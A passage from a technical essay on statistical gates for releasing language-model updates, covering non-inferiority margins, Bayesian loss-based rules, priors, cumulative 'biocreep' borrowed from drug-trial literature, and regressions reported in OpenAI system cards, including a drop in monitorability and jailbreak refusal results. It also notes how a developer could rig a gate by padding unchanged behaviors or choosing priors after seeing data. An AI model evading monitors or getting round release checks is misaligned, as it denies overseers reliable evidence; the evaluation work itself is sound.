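With R at 0.8, the developer would tolerate a net loss of 6.0 points in the original example, where 54.3 percent of prompts are not tied, but only 1.7 points under the stricter tone rule, where 15.6 percent are not tied. The net benefit is therefore the better scale for the margin. The developer can look for an upper limit on M by comparing a version it once withdrew with the model that version had replaced.

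Even on that scale, a single margin covers harms of very different severity. A margin of 2 points allows 20 more losses than wins per 1,000 prompts, whether the losses are awkward compliments or endorsements of a harmful plan. Tightening the margin doesn't solve this, because enough wins on tone can offset the serious losses even when the margin is zero.

### Gating the worst outcomes separately

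Evans and colleagues suggest that a trial could use outcome ranking alongside a non-inferiority test, with both as primary analyses. A developer can adapt this into a mixed gate. For the 1,000-prompt example, it might require all of the following:

- Dangerous validation: the upper limit for δ is below 0.1 points.
- Fabrication: the upper limit for δ is below 0.5 points.
- Overall comparison: the lower limit for the net benefit is above −2 points.

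The new model easily passes the overall comparison, with a lower limit of +4.2 points. It also passes the separate fabrication test if the two models fabricate equally often on the 13 prompts decided at the first step. That test has to include those prompts because a fabrication still harms the user even when a more serious outcome has already decided the comparison.

The new model fails on dangerous validation. Its estimated regression is 0.3 points, with a score interval from about −0.5 to +1.1 points. The result is inconclusive because 1,000 prompts are far too few to rule out an unacceptable regression. The win ratio of 1.38 did not reflect this. If 1.3 percent of prompts remain discordant, a test with 90 percent power would need about 137,000 prompts in total, or a smaller, reweighted sample focused on risky subjects.

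The new model must pass all three tests, so each can keep its 2.5 percent error rate. The overall comparison should still put serious outcomes first, so that the new model can't win a prompt on tone if it fabricated something and the old model did not.

A composite verdict eliminates the most tests when a gate covers many mild behaviors. If a developer tests four serious behaviors separately and combines eight mild ones into a single comparison, the gate has five tests instead of twelve. If the tests are independent and each has 90 percent power, an unchanged model's chance of passing all of them rises from 28 to 59 percent. As with pooling, the developer loses the guarantee that no mild behavior has worsened beyond its own margin.

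## When is a Bayesian decision rule better?

The gates described so far limit the false-pass rate, usually to 2.5 percent, regardless of how bad a wrong release would be compared with holding back a good model. A Bayesian decision rule takes the consequences of both errors into account. It can also use what the developer knew before the test, which helps when data are scarce but can mislead when an update is unlike earlier ones.

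### The probability that a regression is acceptable

In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution describes what an analyst believes about a quantity before the test. Bayes' theorem combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution, which describes the updated belief. A Bayesian gate releases the new model if

P(δ < Δ, given the data) > c

where c is a threshold fixed in advance. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, describes success criteria of the same form for drugs.

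Suppose the old model overpraises in 100 of 1,000 responses and the new one in 115 of another 1,000, and Δ is 3 points. The beta-binomial model gives the probability in three steps:

1. Start with a flat prior for each model, under which every behavior rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. This is the distribution Beta(1, 1).
2. Add the data. After x events in n responses, the posterior is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), which gives Beta(101, 901) for the old model and Beta(116, 886) for the new one.
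3. Draw a rate at random from each posterior, subtract the old from the new, and repeat many thousands of times.

About 86 percent of the differences are below 3 points, and about 14 percent are below zero. The new model is therefore probably worse than the old one, but probably by a tolerable amount. The ordinary 95 percent interval, from −1.2 to +4.2 points, does not give either probability directly, and the model fails the non-inferiority test.

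When both models answer the same prompts, the analyst replaces the two beta distributions with a single Dirichlet distribution over the four possible outcomes for each prompt. In the original praise example, 50 responses were newly bad and 44 were newly good across 1,576 prompts, which gives a probability of about 99.6 percent that the regression is below 2 percentage points.

With flat priors and samples this large, the posterior probability of an unacceptable regression almost equals the P value of the non-inferiority test, here 0.14. Requiring a 97.5 percent posterior probability that any regression is acceptable therefore gives nearly the same verdicts as that test. FDA calls this approach calibration to the type I error rate. A posterior probability is easier to read, but the verdict changes only if the developer also considers the consequences of each decision or uses prior information.

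### Putting a price on each mistake

Let P be the posterior probability that the regression is acceptable. If releasing an unacceptable model costs R times as much as holding back an acceptable one, the expected cost of releasing is R × (1 − P) and the expected cost of holding is P. Releasing is cheaper if

P > R / (R + 1)

If R is 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. In the example, releasing has an expected loss of 1.39 units and holding 0.86, so the developer holds the model. The table shows how the threshold changes with R. The last column gives the most bad responses the new model could produce in 1,000 and still pass, if the old model produced 100.

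| Cost ratio R | Threshold | New model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 130 |
| 3 | 75% | 120 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 111 |
| 39 | 97.5% | 103 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 98 |

The conventional 97.5 percent threshold is appropriate if wrongly releasing a model is 39 times as bad as wrongly withholding it. That threshold may be too strict for clumsy compliments and too lenient for advice to stop taking medicine. In the example, the model should be released if wrongly releasing it is less than about 6 times as bad as wrongly withholding it.

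The developer can also keep testing. Perfect knowledge of δ would remove the expected loss of 0.86 units, so further testing is worth at most 0.86 times the loss from wrongly holding back a good model. A larger test is better than either immediate decision if it costs much less than this and would probably show which decision is right.

### Removing the cliff at Δ

These losses jump at the margin. Releasing a model with a regression of 2.9 points incurs no loss, while a regression of 3.1 points incurs the same loss as one of 20 points. If harm grows with the number of extra events, a loss that grows with δ is more realistic.

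Suppose releasing a model gains one unit for each point by which the regression stays below the margin and loses ten units for each point above it. Averaged over the posterior, releasing the model in the example gains 1.6 units and loses 1.0, so the developer now releases it. The decision changes because a regression that exceeds the margin would probably do so only slightly, by 0.7 points on average. The developer would hold the model only if the loss per point above the margin were more than about 16 times the gain per point below it.

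If points above and below the margin count equally, the developer releases the new model whenever the posterior mean of the regression is below Δ. But if nobody has tested either model, flat priors give a mean regression of zero, so the developer would release the new model without any data. Counting points above the margin ten times as heavily prevents this, because flat priors leave a large chance of an enormous regression.

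A loss function can cover more than one behavior. FDA allows it to include safety as well as effectiveness, and a developer could subtract the value of better coding from the harm of extra flattery. As with a composite verdict, a large enough benefit can then outweigh a serious harm, unless the model must also pass a separate test for that harm.

### What past updates can add

A prior is most valuable when it brings in relevant results from outside the test. The FDA gives the example of Rebyota, a treatment approved in 2022 for recurrent gut infections. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial formally included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product.

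A developer has similar evidence from earlier updates. Suppose that, after allowing for sampling error, past changes in the rate of overpraise average zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer could use a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation as the prior for δ. The next table gives the probability of a regression below 3 points under this prior and three others. The old model again has 100 bad responses in 1,000.

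| Prior for δ | New model untested | 115 bad responses | 160 bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat for both models' rates | 13% | 86% | 2% |
| Past updates: mean 0, spread 1 point | 99.9% | 99.9% | 92% |
| Mixture: half past updates, half mean 0, spread 10 | 81% | 97% | 5% |
| Skeptical: mean 3, spread 2 | 50% | 81% | 5% |

With the past-updates prior and a threshold of 91 percent, the developer would release a model whose measured rate of overpraise had risen from 10 to 16 percent. It would also release a model without testing it. The prior carries as much information as about 1,900 responses from each model, nearly twice as much as the test. FDA calls the 1,900 figure the prior's effective sample size and recommends comparing it with the size of the trial. It describes the same danger in trials of children's medicines, where adult results used at full strength in the prior can meet the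 success criterion before any child enters the trial and can overwhelm the children's data afterward.

The mixture in the third row is a robust prior. It gives equal weight to the possibility that this update resembles past ones and the possibility that past updates are little help in predicting it. If the new data contain 115 bad responses, the weight on past updates rises to 80 percent and the model passes, but if they contain 160, it falls to about 3 percent and the model fails. The initial weight still matters, because if it were 80 percent, an untested model would have a 92 percent chance of being acceptable and would pass. The gate therefore also needs a minimum amount of new data.

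With a skeptical prior, it takes more evidence to reach a favorable conclusion. FDA suggests using one in cases such as a drug trial where closely related drugs have repeatedly failed. The skeptical prior in the table assigns a 50% probability to a regression beyond the margin, which would suit a new training method that has caused problems before.

A developer can also borrow earlier data for only the old model. If an earlier test found 100 events in 1,000 responses, a power prior with a discount of one half counts them as 50 in 500. This raises the probability in the main example only from 86 to 88 percent, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the new model. Borrowing assumes that the prompts, the grader and the deployment have not changed.

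The record of past updates may be biased. If it includes only released models, it omits the candidates that regressed too far and makes updates look safer than they are. The FDA asks drug companies to show that they did not select favorable studies for their priors, and a developer should include its rejected candidates for the same reason.

### Pulling many estimates together

When a gate covers many behaviors, a hierarchical model lets each estimate borrow from the others. It treats the true differences as draws from a common distribution with standard deviation τ. The estimate for behavior j becomes

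B × (its own estimate) + (1 − B) × (average over all behaviors)

B = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Noisy estimates have a small B and move further toward the average. The FDA cites the use of such a model to estimate the effect of the diabetes drug liraglutide in four regions of the world.

This shrinkage can correct an estimate that looks bad by chance. In the earlier example of 20 unchanged behaviors, the worst estimate is typically a regression of about 1.2 points. Judged without the other behaviors, that behavior has a 90 percent probability of being within a 2-point margin, just below the 91 percent threshold. If τ is half a point and the average difference is zero, shrinkage reduces the estimated regression to 0.5 points and raises the probability above 99.9 percent.

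The same calculation can hide a real regression. Suppose one behavior has an estimated regression of 3 points and the other 19 behaviors average zero. Considered alone, the first behavior has a 5 percent probability of being within the margin. With τ fixed at half a point, shrinkage raises that probability to 96 percent, and the behavior passes.

Estimating τ from the current test helps, because the outlier is evidence that behaviors differ. If the other 19 estimates vary no more than sampling error would produce, the probability falls to about 75 percent, and the developer holds back the model. But with 99 unchanged behaviors instead of 19, the outlier has little effect on the estimate of τ, and the probability rises above 99.9 percent. A developer could therefore hide a regression by adding behaviors that never change.

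Shrinkage is reasonable only if the behaviors are exchangeable, meaning that the developer has no reason beforehand to expect one to change more than another. FDA's counterexample is a cancer drug that should work better in patients whose tumors carry its molecular target. Similarly, training on users' thumbs-up ratings is more likely to affect sycophancy than arithmetic. A developer can shrink estimates within groups of similar behaviors, but it should judge each of the most serious behaviors on its own data.

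### Choosing which prompt to test next

Bayesian methods can also reduce the number of responses needed. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each prompt in a benchmark its own pass rate, the probability that a response to it is satisfactory. They put a beta prior on each rate and update it after every response. Their main summary is the number of prompts whose pass rate exceeds a chosen level.

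After each response, their greedy algorithm calculates how much one more response to each prompt should reduce the variance of that number, then samples the prompt with the largest expected reduction. It therefore samples more from prompts whose pass rates are not yet clearly above or below the chosen level.

Kher and colleagues compared this greedy algorithm with cycling through the prompts equally. The greedy algorithm needed 43 to 44 percent fewer responses on 15 household tasks in a simulated environment and 27 questions requiring web searches. It needed more than 50 percent fewer on MT-Bench, where a grader chose between two models' answers to 80 prompts. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, it needed only slightly fewer when the required refusal rate was 95 percent, because the model refused most requests almost every time and confirming such a high rate took many responses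 to each request. At required rates of 80 percent or less, it needed 54 to 84 percent fewer.

As with Cacioli's updates, the MT-Bench average hid differences between individual prompts. Each model won about half the comparisons overall, but the grader preferred one model more than 75 percent of the time on 23 prompts and preferred the other that often on about 20.

To compare two systems, Kher and colleagues choose the prompt that is most informative about both and collect a response from each. In a simulation, this identified the better system in 84 percent of runs, compared with 73 percent for equal sampling. But a non-inferiority gate has to rule out a regression of a given size, and identifying the better system doesn't settle that, because the other system may be only slightly worse.

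Their model also treats the benchmark as a fixed set of independent prompts. It accounts for randomness in a language model's responses to those prompts, but not for the error from sampling those prompts rather than others. The reported savings therefore apply best when each response is expensive and the goal is to assess behavior on those particular prompts.

### Can a developer stop whenever it likes?

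A posterior probability depends on the data and the prior, not on why the developer stopped collecting data. The developer can therefore check the results as often as it likes and release a model once its probability of being acceptable reaches 91 percent. If the prior correctly describes the models being tested, at least 91 percent of the released models will be acceptable on average, because each had at least that probability when it was released.

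That guarantee covers only the models that pass. Repeated checking still raises the false-pass rate, which is the chance that a model that ought to fail will pass. With flat priors and a 97.5 percent threshold, this rate rises about as fast as it does in the ordinary test. If the developer can keep checking indefinitely as data accumulate, a model exactly at the margin will eventually pass.

There is a limit for unacceptable models as a group. If π is the prior probability that a model is acceptable, the chance that an unacceptable model drawn from the prior ever reaches the threshold c is at most

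[π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − c) / c]

At a threshold of 97.5 percent, the limit is 2.6 percent if π is 50 percent and 23 percent if π is 90 percent. The more the developer trusts its models beforehand, the less evidence a bad model needs to pass. The limit is an average over all bad models, so those just beyond the margin can pass much more often than those far beyond it.

A developer that wants to limit the false-pass rate therefore has to plan its checks and calibrate the threshold, as in a frequentist sequential test. The FDA notes that a skeptical prior can serve the same purpose as a stricter rule, because it counteracts lucky early results.

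### What regulators accept

According to Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, FDA's January draft permits Bayesian methods but expects explicit success criteria, justified priors, and an evaluation of the design's performance before the trial starts. FDA accepts three ways of setting the threshold: calibrating it to the type I error rate, interpreting the posterior probability directly, or weighing benefits against risks, which can include a formal loss function. A design that isn't calibrated to the type I error rate needs FDA's agreement. FDA issued the draft for comment, and it is not binding.

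The European Medicines Agency plans to publish its final position on Bayesian methods in June 2028. Its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists open questions, including what should replace control of the type I error rate when a trial borrows outside data. Van de Ven's *Perspectives on Bayesian statistics in regulatory decision making* raises the related question of how to ensure that different statistical approaches test a drug equally severely.

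A language model developer usually has no regulator to approve its prior. In the main example, it could justify releasing the model by lowering the cost ratio from 10 to 5, or by keeping the ratio and using the past-updates prior. A developer that chooses the prior and the cost ratio after seeing the data can get almost any decision.

Writing down the prior, the costs, the threshold and the planned checks before the test prevents this kind of adjustment, but a developer can still prespecify a generous prior. The developer can expose a generous prior by simulating many tests with a known true regression, applying the complete rule to each, and counting the releases. The table shows the approximate release rates for the four earlier priors, with 1,000 responses per model, an old rate of 10 percent, and a threshold of 10/11.

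| Prior | No true change | True regression of 3 points | True regression of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 82% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| Past updates | over 99% | 98% | 53% |
| Mixture | 96% | 32% | under 1% |
| Skeptical | 74% | 5% | under 0.1% |

A Bayesian rule with the past-updates prior releases a model at the margin 98 percent of the time, even though the prior sounds reasonable when described in words. One defense is that such models are extremely rare if the prior is right. FDA makes a similar argument when it advises against using the type I error rate to measure a prior's contribution, since that rate assumes a situation that is unlikely under the prior. But a release gate exists to catch the update that breaks the pattern of past updates, so that situation is the one that matters most.

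A Bayesian rule is most useful for internal decisions, when the developer has relevant past results and can justify the losses it assigns to wrong decisions. Readers of a public claim that a model is non-inferior may not share the developer's prior, so a flat prior with a calibrated threshold is easier for them to trust.

The developer can still publish a prior-based result in a form others can check. The European Medicines Agency mentions one method, tipping-point analysis, which finds the priors at which the verdict changes. In the main example, with a cost ratio of 10 and a normal prior centered on zero, the model passes if the prior's standard deviation is below about 3.4 points. Readers who think updates often change overpraise by more than that would hold the model back.

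## How do tolerated regressions add up over successive updates?

The gates described so far test one update at a time. Once a new model is released, it becomes the baseline for the next test, which therefore doesn't count any performance already lost. Medical researchers call the resulting decline biocreep, or creep. Schumi and Wittes explain it with three drugs. Drug A clearly beats placebo, B passes a non-inferiority test against A that uses a wide margin, and C then passes one against B. C may be less effective than A and, if the margins were too wide, even less effective than placebo.

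### Ten small losses

Suppose a model flatters users in 5 percent of its responses, the margin Δ is 1 percentage point, and each comparison has a standard error of 0.3 points. Reaching that standard error takes about 3,300 shared prompts if the two models differ on 3 percent of them. A new model passes if its estimated regression is below 1 − 1.96 × 0.3, or about 0.41 points.

If every candidate update truly adds 0.3 points to the rate, each has about a 65 percent chance of passing, and the developer can replace any that fail. The developer needs 15 or 16 candidates on average to get ten releases, which together bring the rate to 8 percent. None of the ten is a false pass, because each regression is within the margin.

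The next table shows which regressions contribute most. The last column multiplies the first two.

| True regression, in points | Chance of passing | Average rise per candidate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 52% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 2.5% | 0.03 |

Creep comes mainly from losses well inside the margin. A larger test makes creep worse because it passes these small losses more often. With four times as many prompts, an update that makes the model 0.3 points worse passes more than 99 percent of the time.

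Creep also depends on how much the candidates differ. If their true regressions average 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, the gate removes many of the bad ones, and the released updates raise the rate by only about 0.01 points on average. If every candidate is worse by the same 0.3 points, every update the gate releases raises the rate by 0.3 points. The greatest danger is therefore training that consistently makes candidates slightly worse in the same way, for example by rewarding flattery.

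### When creep occurs in simulated drug trials

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated 1,000 series of 11 trials for each setting. The first trial compared a drug with placebo, and the true event rate on placebo was 1.5 times the rate on the drug. Each later trial compared a new drug with the approved drug that had the highest estimated effect. The trial had to show that the new drug kept at least half of that effect.

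They counted the series that approved at least one ineffective drug, defined as one for which the event rate on placebo was at most 1.1 times the rate on the drug. They also counted harmful drugs, which were worse than placebo. The table gives the worst results across nine assumptions about the new drugs, with 100 events per trial.

| Drug effects across trials | Series approving an ineffective drug | Series approving a harmful drug |
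|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Share who can benefit falls from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |

With constant effects, several settings produced no approvals of ineffective drugs. Everson-Stewart and Emerson conclude that creep is rare unless the constancy assumption fails. When it did fail, larger trials gave less protection. With 500 events per trial and a falling share of patients who could benefit, up to 10.2 percent of series still led to approval of an ineffective drug.

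Another of their settings is closer to a series of model updates. The effects of new drugs varied little, and their average was slightly below the current standard's effect instead of at a fixed level. This raised the share of series in which an ineffective drug was approved from 0 to 23.3 percent. A new language model often inherits data and training methods from its predecessor, so its behavior rate is also likely to be close to its predecessor's, even if that rate has shifted over earlier updates.

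When effects were constant, the results were almost the same whether new drugs were compared with the approved drug that had the highest estimated effect or with the one that made it easiest for an ineffective drug to pass. But neither rule matches the practice of comparing each new model only with the one in use, because neither always chooses the latest approved drug.

### Has creep happened in practice?

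The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, looked for creep in FDA's approvals. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) examined 175 applications for new drugs, 18 of which FDA had approved mainly on non-inferiority evidence. FDA had approved some of the comparison drugs based on comparisons with another active drug, so chains of comparisons existed. But FDA officials told GAO that later trials would most likely keep the same comparison drug unless the newer one proved superior.

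FDA Law Blog's *GAO issues report on non-inferiority studies* (2010) summarized GAO's review as finding no evidence of creep. Psychiatric News' *FDA Reviews Use of Controversial Clinical Trials Design* described it as confirming that FDA had minimized the potential for creep. This is limited reassurance, because GAO explains that without a placebo group, nobody can determine whether creep has occurred.

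In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) collected the results of 63 registered trials. On average, the new treatments did better than the old ones, which suggests that treatments are not getting worse overall. But the average covers many diseases, so treatments for one of them could still be getting worse.

Gladstone and Vach (2014) later reached a less reassuring result in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. They assumed that 69 percent of the treatments entering trials were truly worse than the old ones. Under the margins and sample sizes of 174 actual trials, the median probability that a passing treatment was worse was 56 percent. This is compatible with the earlier finding. The margins would have allowed a decline if most new treatments had been worse, but the average treatment was apparently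 good enough to prevent one.

*A victim of its own progress*, a review of trials in migraine prevention, considers the risk real in that field, which has several similar drugs. It recommends basing margins at least partly on the original drug's placebo trials. Poor trial conduct can increase the risk. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 percent of participants switch to the other treatment, the false-pass rate can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent, and each inferior treatment that passes lowers the standard for the next trial.

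### Approval policies for software that keeps changing

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied creep in diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They measured the software's sensitivity and specificity, so higher was better. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points on either measure and improved at least one. They compared six policies:

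- Blind approves every update.
- Reset tests each update against the latest approved version.
- Baseline tests it against the original version.
- BAC, for "bad approval count", tests it against every version approved so far.
- BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", uses the same tests but permits more errors after proven improvements.
- Fixed never approves an update.

Only BAC and BABR limit errors across the whole series. An approval is bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version, so the definition includes creep. BAC kept the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. Each candidate uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the candidate's test leaves the window.

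BABR increases the allowance each time an approved version proves superior to the benchmark, which is the last version to have passed this same test. Ordinary approvals don't increase it, because a manufacturer could otherwise earn more allowance by alternating between two equally acceptable versions.

The table shows sensitivity in three of the simulations, each of which Feng and colleagues ran 50 times.

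| Policy | Updates slowly worsen: final sensitivity | Updates improve, then alternate: final sensitivity | Updates use more training data: average sensitivity over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Uninformative | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

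In the first simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Under Reset, both ended about 7 points lower, even though every approved update had to show an improvement. A language model could similarly get worse on both flattery and fabrication if each update improved one but worsened the other by more.

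Baseline prevented this decline but failed in the second simulation, where the original version was so weak that later versions could lose much of their improvement and still pass.

In the third simulation, most updates were improvements, and the tests delayed the gains. All the policies that allowed updates still ended within a point of one another. Requiring a test against the latest version lowered average sensitivity by about 8 points compared with Blind, and the stricter error control of BAC and BABR lowered it by only another 1.5 points. In a further simulation with large improvements, average sensitivity was 79.0 percent under Blind, 77.1 under Reset, 75.7 under BABR and 75.3 under BAC.

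These results assume that the patients and the data source stay the same. When the versions' relative performance changed over time, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for never updating. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the earlier error control requires data from the same distribution throughout.

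### What should the next model have to match?

The next table applies five rules with a 1-point margin to the flattery example. It shows the highest true rate that a series of releases could approach without any false pass. In the second column, the rate starts at 5 percent and only rises, while in the third it first falls to 3 percent and then rises.

| Rule | Rate only rises from 5% | Rate falls to 3%, then rises |
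|---|---|---|
| Compare with the latest model | No limit | No limit |
| Compare with a fixed reference at 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Compare with the best past version | 6% | 4% |
| Allow total losses of 2 points | 7% | 5% |
| Every fifth release must beat the last benchmark | 9%, then below 5% | 7%, then below 3% |

A fixed reference stops small losses from accumulating without limit. If each update adds 0.3 points to the behavior rate, the first passes 65 percent of the time, the second 27 percent and the third 5 percent. As with Baseline, the developer can lose gains made after the reference was set. The comparison also becomes less precise as models grow less like the reference. If the discordant share rises from 3 to 6 percent, a model with the same behavior rate as the reference passes 65 percent of the time instead of 92.

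A fixed reference can also become too easy to match as users' requests change. An old model may do badly on the kinds of requests that people began making after its release. If it flatters users in 8 percent of responses to today's prompts, a 1-point margin allows a new model to do so in almost 9 percent. Adding a ceiling on the rate itself would prevent this, but the developer would have to reset the ceiling whenever the prompts or the grader changed.

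Comparing each new model with the best past version protects earlier gains, but the version with the lowest measured rate may have scored lowest by chance. If ten versions all have a true rate of 5 percent and each is measured on its own 3,300 prompts, the lowest measured rate averages about 4.4 percent. An equally good new model would then look about 0.6 percentage points worse than the stored result. Rerunning the chosen version on fresh prompts removes this bias.

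New prompts or a new grader may also change which version is best. The developer can deal with this by running several past versions on the same prompts and requiring the new model to be non-inferior to each. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design*, a design for finding the shortest adequate course of treatment, similarly avoids creep by testing all durations in one trial. If a gate covers many behaviors, however, a different past version may be best on each, and the new model would then have to match a combination of low rates that no single model has achieved.

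A total budget for loss makes the long-term limit explicit, but enforcing it one update at a time takes many more prompts. Dividing 2 points equally among ten updates leaves a margin of 0.2 points each and requires about 79,000 prompts per test instead of 3,150. Adding up the measured losses gives an imprecise total. If the ten estimates have independent errors, their sum has a standard error of 0.95 points, so its upper confidence limit is almost 1.9 points above the estimate. Comparing the latest model directly with the one in use when the budget began is much more precise, although it lets gains offset losses.

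Budgets also depend on the prompts and the grader. A loss of 0.3 points on last year's prompts and another 0.3 on this year's can't be added to get the total loss for either year's users. When the prompts or the grader change, the developer has to rerun the starting model under the new setup to find out how much of the budget remains. Starting a new budget instead would leave out all the losses so far.

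A periodic superiority requirement forces the developer to recover what it has lost, provided the comparison is with the last benchmark rather than the latest model. If the rate has risen from 5 to 6.2 percent, a model at 5.2 percent could prove superior to the latest model without returning to 5 percent. The requirement can also block good models. With a standard error of 0.3 points, 90 percent power requires a true improvement of about 1 point, which is impossible if the benchmark's rate is already 0.5 percent. Stale test prompts also make a proof of superiority unreliable.

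The practice FDA officials described to GAO is a workable compromise. The developer keeps one reference until a newer model proves superior to it, and then that model becomes the reference. This protects demonstrated gains, though not improvements too small to prove, and it never blocks a release merely because it brings no improvement.

### Replacing a retired reference

Each of these remedies requires the developer to keep an old model running. Stored responses are enough if only the grader changes, but not if the prompts change or if users' later messages depend on the model's earlier replies.

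If the reference has to be retired, the developer can first compare it with its successor on a large set of shared prompts. Later tests compare new models with the successor, and the analyst adds the two differences:

δ(new − reference) = δ(new − successor) + δ(successor − reference)

With independent errors, the variances add too. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.3 points, a chain of three has a standard error of 0.52. The upper confidence limit is 1.02 points above the estimate, so a new model with no measured loss would fail a 1-point margin. Everson-Stewart and Emerson tested what happens when analysts ignore the uncertainty in the comparison drug's estimated effect. In the worst setting, 48 percent of series led to approval of an ineffective drug and 36 percent to approval of a harmful one.

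The addition also assumes that the gap between the successor and the reference is the same on today's prompts as on the old ones. The developer can't check this once the reference model is gone, so it should keep that model's weights if it has them. A company that builds its product on another developer's model may not be able to do this.

Feng and colleagues doubt that an automated policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that human experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, with automated approvals in between. For a language model, the reviewers could use current prompts to choose a new reference model while the old one still runs, and publish the gap between the two so that the accumulated loss stays on record.

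## What do published release decisions show?

Developers publish test results for new models in system cards and sometimes explain release decisions to the press. These disclosures can show that a new model measured worse than the old one on some behavior, that the developer judged the loss acceptable, and that the developer used a rule set in advance to make that judgment. The OpenAI disclosures discussed here contain many examples of the first two but almost no evidence of the third. Other developers may make release decisions differently.

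### Regressions in OpenAI's system cards

The table below covers four models that OpenAI released. The first two rows come from the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and the last two from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a model's misbehavior, partly by reading its chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering).

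| New model | Reference model | Reported regressions | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 version | Mental health, emotional reliance, sexual and violent content | Slight, and still better than the August version |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Thinking | Harassment, hate, sexual content, emotional reliance, self-harm prompts with images | Mostly light, with improvements under way |
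| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitorability, hateful prompts with images | Better alignment overall; the second is not significant |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Two health tests, cybersecurity chats, extremism | Shorter answers; other safeguards; the third is not significant |

The GPT-5.1 card gives no sample sizes, confidence intervals or tolerance margins. The GPT-6 card gives confidence intervals for some tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and counts for a large set of simulated coding tasks. OpenAI defends the regressions with the reasons in the last column, but does not show that they fall below a margin. It does not present any of these comparisons as a non-inferiority test.

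OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Sol and a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, perform comparably to their predecessors in simulated conversations about mental health. It says the observed differences are not significant, but a non-significant difference does not rule out a regression.

GPT-6 Sol scored 53.2 out of 100 on HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, down from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the drop to answers that were about 45 percent shorter and so covered fewer of the details graders look for. This explanation is plausible because GPT-6 Sol did slightly better on a separate test of clinicians' questions, but it leaves open whether users needed the missing details.

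For cybersecurity chats, GPT-6 Sol's average safety score fell from 0.983 to 0.957. If the score is the share of safe responses, the unsafe share rose from 1.7 to 4.3 percent. OpenAI calls this a modest regression and says refusals are only one of several safeguards. That is a good defense if the other safeguards stop the additional unsafe responses. Comparing the two models with every safeguard switched on could show whether they do.

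Many of the largest improvements come from prompts that earlier models had failed. On one set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent (95 percent interval, 3.6 to 8.1) and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that it built this test to defeat earlier models, although half the prompts came from an attacker that it had not used in training. Its hallucination test uses conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged errors, and Anthropic has a similar test that uses conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. These tests are better evidence that the new models fixed known failures than that they are non-inferior.

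### GPT-5.1 and the choice of reference

The GPT-5.1 card shows how much a verdict can depend on the reference model. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, which was then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. It released GPT-5.1 Instant the next month. The table converts the card's scores into failure rates, so higher numbers are worse.

| Behavior | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant | Change since October, in points |
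|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 74.9% | 5.6% | 11.7% | +6.1 |
| Emotional reliance | 31.2% | 1.4% | 5.5% | +4.1 |
| Sexual content | 21.8% | 4.9% | 8.3% | +3.4 |
| Violence | 17.1% | 4.7% | 6.2% | +1.5 |
| Harassment | 31.7% | 25.5% | 16.4% | −9.1 |
| Hate | 26.0% | 19.4% | 10.3% | −9.1 |

The mental health test covers conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI built these tests from difficult conversations, so the rates are far higher than in ordinary use. It used language models to grade the responses. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the card has almost no detail about the tests' contents beyond their category names.

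GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version on every measure, but its failure rate on mental health was about twice that of the October version. OpenAI published both comparisons and called the increase in failures slight. Readers can't tell how certain that increase is without knowing the number of conversations tested. Assuming independent samples, the 95 percent interval for the 6.1-point difference would run from about −1.6 to +13.8 points with 100 conversations per model, and from about +3.7 to +8.5 points with 1,000.

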